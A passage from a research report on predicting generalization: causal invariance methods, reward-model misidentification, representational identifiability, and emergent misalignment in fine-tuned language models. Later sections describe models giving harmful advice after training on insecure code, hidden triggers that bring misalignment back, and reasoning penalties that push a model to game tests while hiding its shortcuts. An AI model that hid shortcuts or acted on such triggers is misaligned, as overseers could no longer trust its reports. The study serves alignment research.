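Every method does worst with the small set of clearly causal features. Three of the five methods do slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features, so discarding some features may help a little. IRM does much worse than the ordinary network with every feature set.

Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, because the tasks probably violate its assumptions. They conclude that supporters of causal methods should now provide real datasets on which these methods succeed. Having too few environments could also explain why IRM failed on some tasks, but not why hand-picked causal features failed, since no method had to find those.

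### Inferring the causal structure first

IRM assumes that the label's relationship to the right features is stable. Behnam and Wang note that other causal structures require different invariances. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features' distribution for a given label should be stable instead. In a third structure, the overall distribution of the features should be stable. Enforcing the wrong invariance can remove useful information. Their method measures how badly a representation violates each invariance during training and gives the most weight to the one that fits best.

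The method usually identified the correct structure when that structure was known in advance. With 5,000 simulated samples, it was right in at least 95% of runs. On data generated from published causal networks, it was right in 15 to 19 of 20 runs, depending on the network. In 92% of runs on a version of Colored MNIST, it chose the structure in which the label causes the features, which Behnam and Wang consider correct. The resulting predictors still did badly in the reversed test.

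| Method | Stability condition | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 27.2% |
| IRM | Label given features | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | Features given label | 10.3% |
| Behnam and Wang's method | Chosen from the data | 45.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so even the best of these methods often relied on colour. CIRCE enforces the condition that Behnam and Wang's method usually selected, but its accuracy is about what a network would get by using only colour.

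Behnam and Wang say IRM failed because it assumes the wrong structure. This explanation is doubtful, because in Colored MNIST the digit's shape satisfies both conditions and colour violates both, so either condition singles out shape. Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar observation about their original version, in which IRM reached 66.9% with about five times as many images per environment, a different network and different settings. How training went is therefore a better explanation for the low scores.

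On the DomainBed datasets, the new method beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points when most of the network was frozen. In the one comparison where the researchers trained the whole network, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%. The researchers also chose the penalty's weight using accuracy in the test domain, which someone predicting how a model will generalize wouldn't have.

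### Did the conditions separate successes from failures?

Violations of the theorems' conditions explain fairly well why invariance brought no benefit in some cases. On the tabular tasks, the supposedly causal relationships weren't stable. On PACS, Behnam and Wang tested all three stability conditions and rejected each at the 5% level for every choice of test domain. IRM had the same accuracy as ordinary training there.

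But violating the conditions didn't always lead to failure. Arjovsky and colleagues ran a simulation with ten causal and ten non-causal dimensions. Their theorem requires about 20 − 10 + 20/10 = 12 environments for a representation that keeps the ten causal dimensions. The simulation used only three, and some versions also had hidden confounders. In all eight versions, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than both ordinary training and invariant causal prediction. The guarantee's conditions are sufficient, so a forecaster can't predict failure from their violation alone.

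On Colored MNIST, IRM can fail even when the guarantee's conditions are met. The two training environments rule out colour in both the 2019 and 2026 experiments, yet IRM's accuracy was 66.9% in 2019 and 21.3% in 2026. A forecast of whether IRM will generalize correctly would therefore have to include the training settings.

Most of these checks also came after the results. Researchers could have tested beforehand whether a relationship was stable across the training environments, but not whether it would remain stable in the next one. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) calls this continued stability a strong assumption that nobody can test on the training data, and expresses doubt that anyone can say much about new domains without an assumption of this kind. The designers of Colored MNIST knew the assumption held because they created the test environment. A hospital that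 adopts a model trained elsewhere has to justify the assumption from medical knowledge or collect labelled cases of its own.

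## What do the results say about reward models and language models?

Nobody can write a formula that scores every answer to every question, so developers of language models often have people compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This adds a second place where a proxy can replace the intended goal, because the reward model may learn the wrong reward before the language model is trained on it.

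### What comparisons determine

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y to another response y' is

P = 1 / (1 + exp( r(x, y') − r(x, y) ))

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. So if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

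The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any function of the prompt to r therefore leaves the formula's result unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless in training, where the language model only has to choose among responses to a given prompt. It could mislead a developer who compares scores across prompts to find where the model does badly. The scale of the rewards also depends on an assumption about how noisy people's choices are, as it does in inverse reinforcement learning.

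### Accurate reward models that reward failure

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward model can predict preferences well and still reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers chose a true reward for each of three simulated robot tasks, used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, and trained a reward model on the labels. A robot then learned from the reward model alone.

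| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with the reward model | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave these robots higher scores than they gave the robots trained on the true reward. So reinforcement learning had worked, but it had found behaviour that the reward models overrated.

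In the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. Let s be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values for positions behind it. The robot should keep |s| small, but the reward model learned to favour lower values of s, including negative ones. Both rules rank positions in front of the mouth the same way, but they rank positions behind it in opposite orders. As a result, the reward model encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. An identifiability analysis could have revealed this ambiguity beforehand, but not which rule the network would learn.

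In the reaching task, the data contained some evidence against the wrong reward. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, the robot performed far better and the reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose slightly. The original reward model could have ignored those inputs, but training didn't find that solution. Across the experiments, accuracy predicted the robot's performance poorly, and a more accurate reward model sometimes led to worse performance.

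Tien and colleagues distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralization, in which the training reward is correct. Here, the robot pursued the reward it received, but that reward was wrong. The reward model's own failure is closer to goal misgeneralization, since its labels were correct and it failed only in unfamiliar situations. But the robot creates those situations by searching for whatever the reward model scores highly, so a forecaster can't specify the distribution shift without first predicting what the search will find.

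### New prompts and new users

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when a reward model should work for prompts and users outside its training data. They treat the texts that a person compares as the treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Differences in reward are then identifiable, even for texts that nobody has compared, under three main assumptions:

- No hidden trait of the users affects both the texts they see and the responses they prefer.
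- The reward depends on the text only through certain latent factors, such as truthfulness and tone.
- Every combination of those factors can occur in the data.

Users often write their own prompts, which can violate the first assumption. For example, doctors ask more technical medical questions than other people and may also prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model without information about the user may learn to reward jargon in answers to technical questions, whoever asks them. The third assumption fails if two factors always occur together. It nearly fails for completeness and brevity, because complete answers are rarely short.

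The first experiment measures the harm from such correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, using existing scores for both. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs of responses without giving the models the scores, then tested them on similar pairs and on conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column below is approximate because it assumes that the differences in scores follow a normal distribution.

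| Correlation in training | Share of training pairs that conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The reward is identifiable in every row because the two factors never correlate perfectly. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about 2,000 training pairs conflict. Yet as the correlation rose, accuracy fell by almost 7 points on conflicting pairs and by less than 2 on similar pairs, which developers normally check. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data resemble the third row.

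In the second experiment, the hidden trait is the user's objective. The experiment uses a well-known dataset in which people judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The people judging helpfulness mostly asked for assistance, while those judging harmlessness tried to elicit harmful answers. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as the harmlessness of responses to ordinary requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's objective in training.

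They compared three designs. The plain model receives the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model extracts one set of features from the text and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a penalty for features that reveal the objective. The table shows each model's accuracy on examples where the prompt didn't match the objective.

| Training prompts that matched the objective | Plain | Two-headed | Adversarial |
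|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training prompt matched the objective, the theory correctly predicted that all three designs would generalize badly. The adversarial design was the best when 90% of prompts matched and the worst when 100% did, so it helped only when training included some mismatched examples. Better data helped more than a better design, since the plain model with randomly assigned prompts did better than the adversarial model at 90%. All three designs received the judge's objective, which developers often don't know.

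Much of the other work on robust reward models tries to remove the influence of length or formatting, but it faces the same limit. If every complete answer in the data is long, no design can determine from those data alone whether people value completeness or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting comparisons between responses that differ in just one factor and asking people to explain their choices. A concise answer and a padded version of it would be one such pair.

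### What is identifiable inside a language model?

If a language model's behaviour in training doesn't reveal what it has learned, its internal representations might. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x). It also has a list g(y) for each token y, which is a word or part of a word. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

exp( f(x) · g(y) )

These lists are not unique, because doubling the first number in every f(x) and halving the first number in every g(y) leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under a diversity condition, two models with the same predictions have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map.

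The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. The logarithm of their ratio is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). If a second model with lists f' and g' makes the same predictions, this must equal (g'(a) − g'(b)) · f'(x). Each pair of tokens gives one such linear equation. If f(x) has M entries, M suitably different pairs determine f'(x), and the solution uses the same matrix A for every text:

f'(x) = A f(x)

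The diversity condition is that enough such pairs exist, which requires at least M + 1 tokens. Language models usually have many more than that. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, while M is on the order of a thousand.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models' lists to differ in length. In that case, only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions must match up to a linear map, and the rest can differ arbitrarily. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, if a linear classifier can use one model's representation of a text to predict how that model would answer "Is the text written in English?", then such a classifier exists for every model with the same predictions.

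These theorems are of limited use for predicting goals because they assume that the models agree on every text, and models that agree everywhere can't generalize differently. Because the proof works separately for each text, if two models agree only on the training texts, a linear map must relate their representations on those texts, but the representations can differ in any way on others.

Real models also agree only approximately. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In their tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the inductive bias of large models may reduce these differences.

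Even with exact agreement, the matrix A can mix any directions, so the theorem doesn't single out one direction as "honesty". Identifying individual concepts requires more assumptions. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's activations are linear mixtures of concepts, and that each concept has few direct connections to others, both within a token and over time. If the concepts' distributions also vary enough with what came before, each concept is identifiable up to order and scale.

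### Which claims about a model's internals can the evidence support?

Researchers often steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, and treat that vector as the model's representation of a trait such as truthfulness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the model's behaviour isn't enough to identify a unique vector. To a first approximation, adding v changes the outputs by Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

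In tests on two models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector to v made little difference. For sentiment in one model, two extraction methods gave vectors more than 120° apart but similar results. Similar results could also mean that neither vector had much effect, which weakens this evidence. The argument is also approximate, and because J changes from prompt to prompt, v₀ would have to be undetectable on every prompt.

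Very small networks provide clearer evidence because researchers can check every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) did this for networks that compute logical functions. It found that several circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could describe the same network equally well.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches claims about a model's internals to the evidence they require. One of its examples is a model that refuses harmful requests.

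| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Someone can read off refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will also work against new attacks |
| For one prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work for other prompts |

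In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording of about half could lead readers to infer more than the evidence supports.

If researchers edit the representation of the coin's position in a CoinRun agent's activations and the agent changes course, the agent uses that representation in the levels they tested. To predict its behaviour in a new kind of level, they also need evidence that the same mechanism will operate there.

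### When narrow training has broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with a security flaw and not mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selection of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, it suggested that a bored user look for expired medication to take. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

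Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when users asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the code.

The fine-tuning data fit both an assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal and one that harms users whenever it can. These assistants differ only on requests that aren't about code, and the data contained none. The data with educational requests fit the malicious assistant less well, which may be why the misaligned answers disappeared. But none of the theorems would have predicted which assistant training would produce, or that the model would give misaligned answers a fifth of the time rather than always or never, and the result surprised even researchers in the field.

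Betley and colleagues don't regard this as goal misgeneralization, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve a goal. The training signal was also wrong, unless the developers wanted insecure code.

Measurements of inductive bias may be more useful for forecasting. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from them how aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fit the data as well while staying better aligned. Training therefore seems to favour the broadly misaligned solution, at least on that dataset.

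Such forecasts can depend on details that seem irrelevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers removed the differences in length but kept the content, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Remedies that leave hidden triggers

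In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the bad behaviour acceptable during training. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but misalignment returned when the questions resembled the harmful training data.

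Identifiability partly explains this. Suppose developers mix insecure code with harmless conversations. The table shows three assistants that such training might produce.

| Assistant | Fits insecure code alone? | Fits the mixture? | Response to an ordinary question in a code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms users in every context | Yes | No | Harmful |
| Harms users in contexts that resemble code | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
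| Writes insecure code but is otherwise normal | Yes | Yes | Normal |

The harmless conversations rule out the first assistant, but neither they nor a test that uses only ordinary questions can distinguish the second from the third. Developers could have worked this out before training, but they couldn't have predicted which of the two assistants they would get.

With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time when a system prompt told them to format their answers as Python strings. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code.

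Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a dataset in which the 20% of recipes that contained fish were poisonous and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and fell as that share increased further. Identifiability can't explain this, because the same possible assistants fit the data at every intermediate share.

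Later training on harmless conversations also left a hidden trigger. Even after 10,000 examples, prompts with code-like features could still produce misaligned answers, much as early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the harmful training examples so that the bad behaviour looks like obedience. The data don't determine whether the model should react to the instruction's meaning or only to its form. In the experiments, prompts with a similar form triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model was trained on its own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

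### Penalties on written reasoning

Suppose a language model writes out its reasoning before answering a coding task, and its developers penalize it whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The model can avoid this penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The penalty alone doesn't determine which it will do, but the rest of the reward may. For example, a solution might earn 1 point if it passes the tests and lose 0.5 points if the model mentions taking a shortcut. Honest attempts might pass 60% of the time and shortcuts 90%.

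| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the model mentions | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the model doesn't mention | 0.9 |

This reward unambiguously favours unmentioned shortcuts. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes likewise shows that the best policy exploits an evaluator's predictable errors. If shortcuts raise the score and the penalty can detect them only in the written reasoning, developers can predict that training will push the model towards hiding them, without knowing anything about inductive bias. The failure would then come from a wrong reward, not from goal misgeneralization.

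The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the theorem describes optimal agents and not how far training moves a model towards them. If honest attempts passed as often as unmentioned shortcuts, the reward wouldn't favour either, and the outcome would depend on the model's inductive bias.
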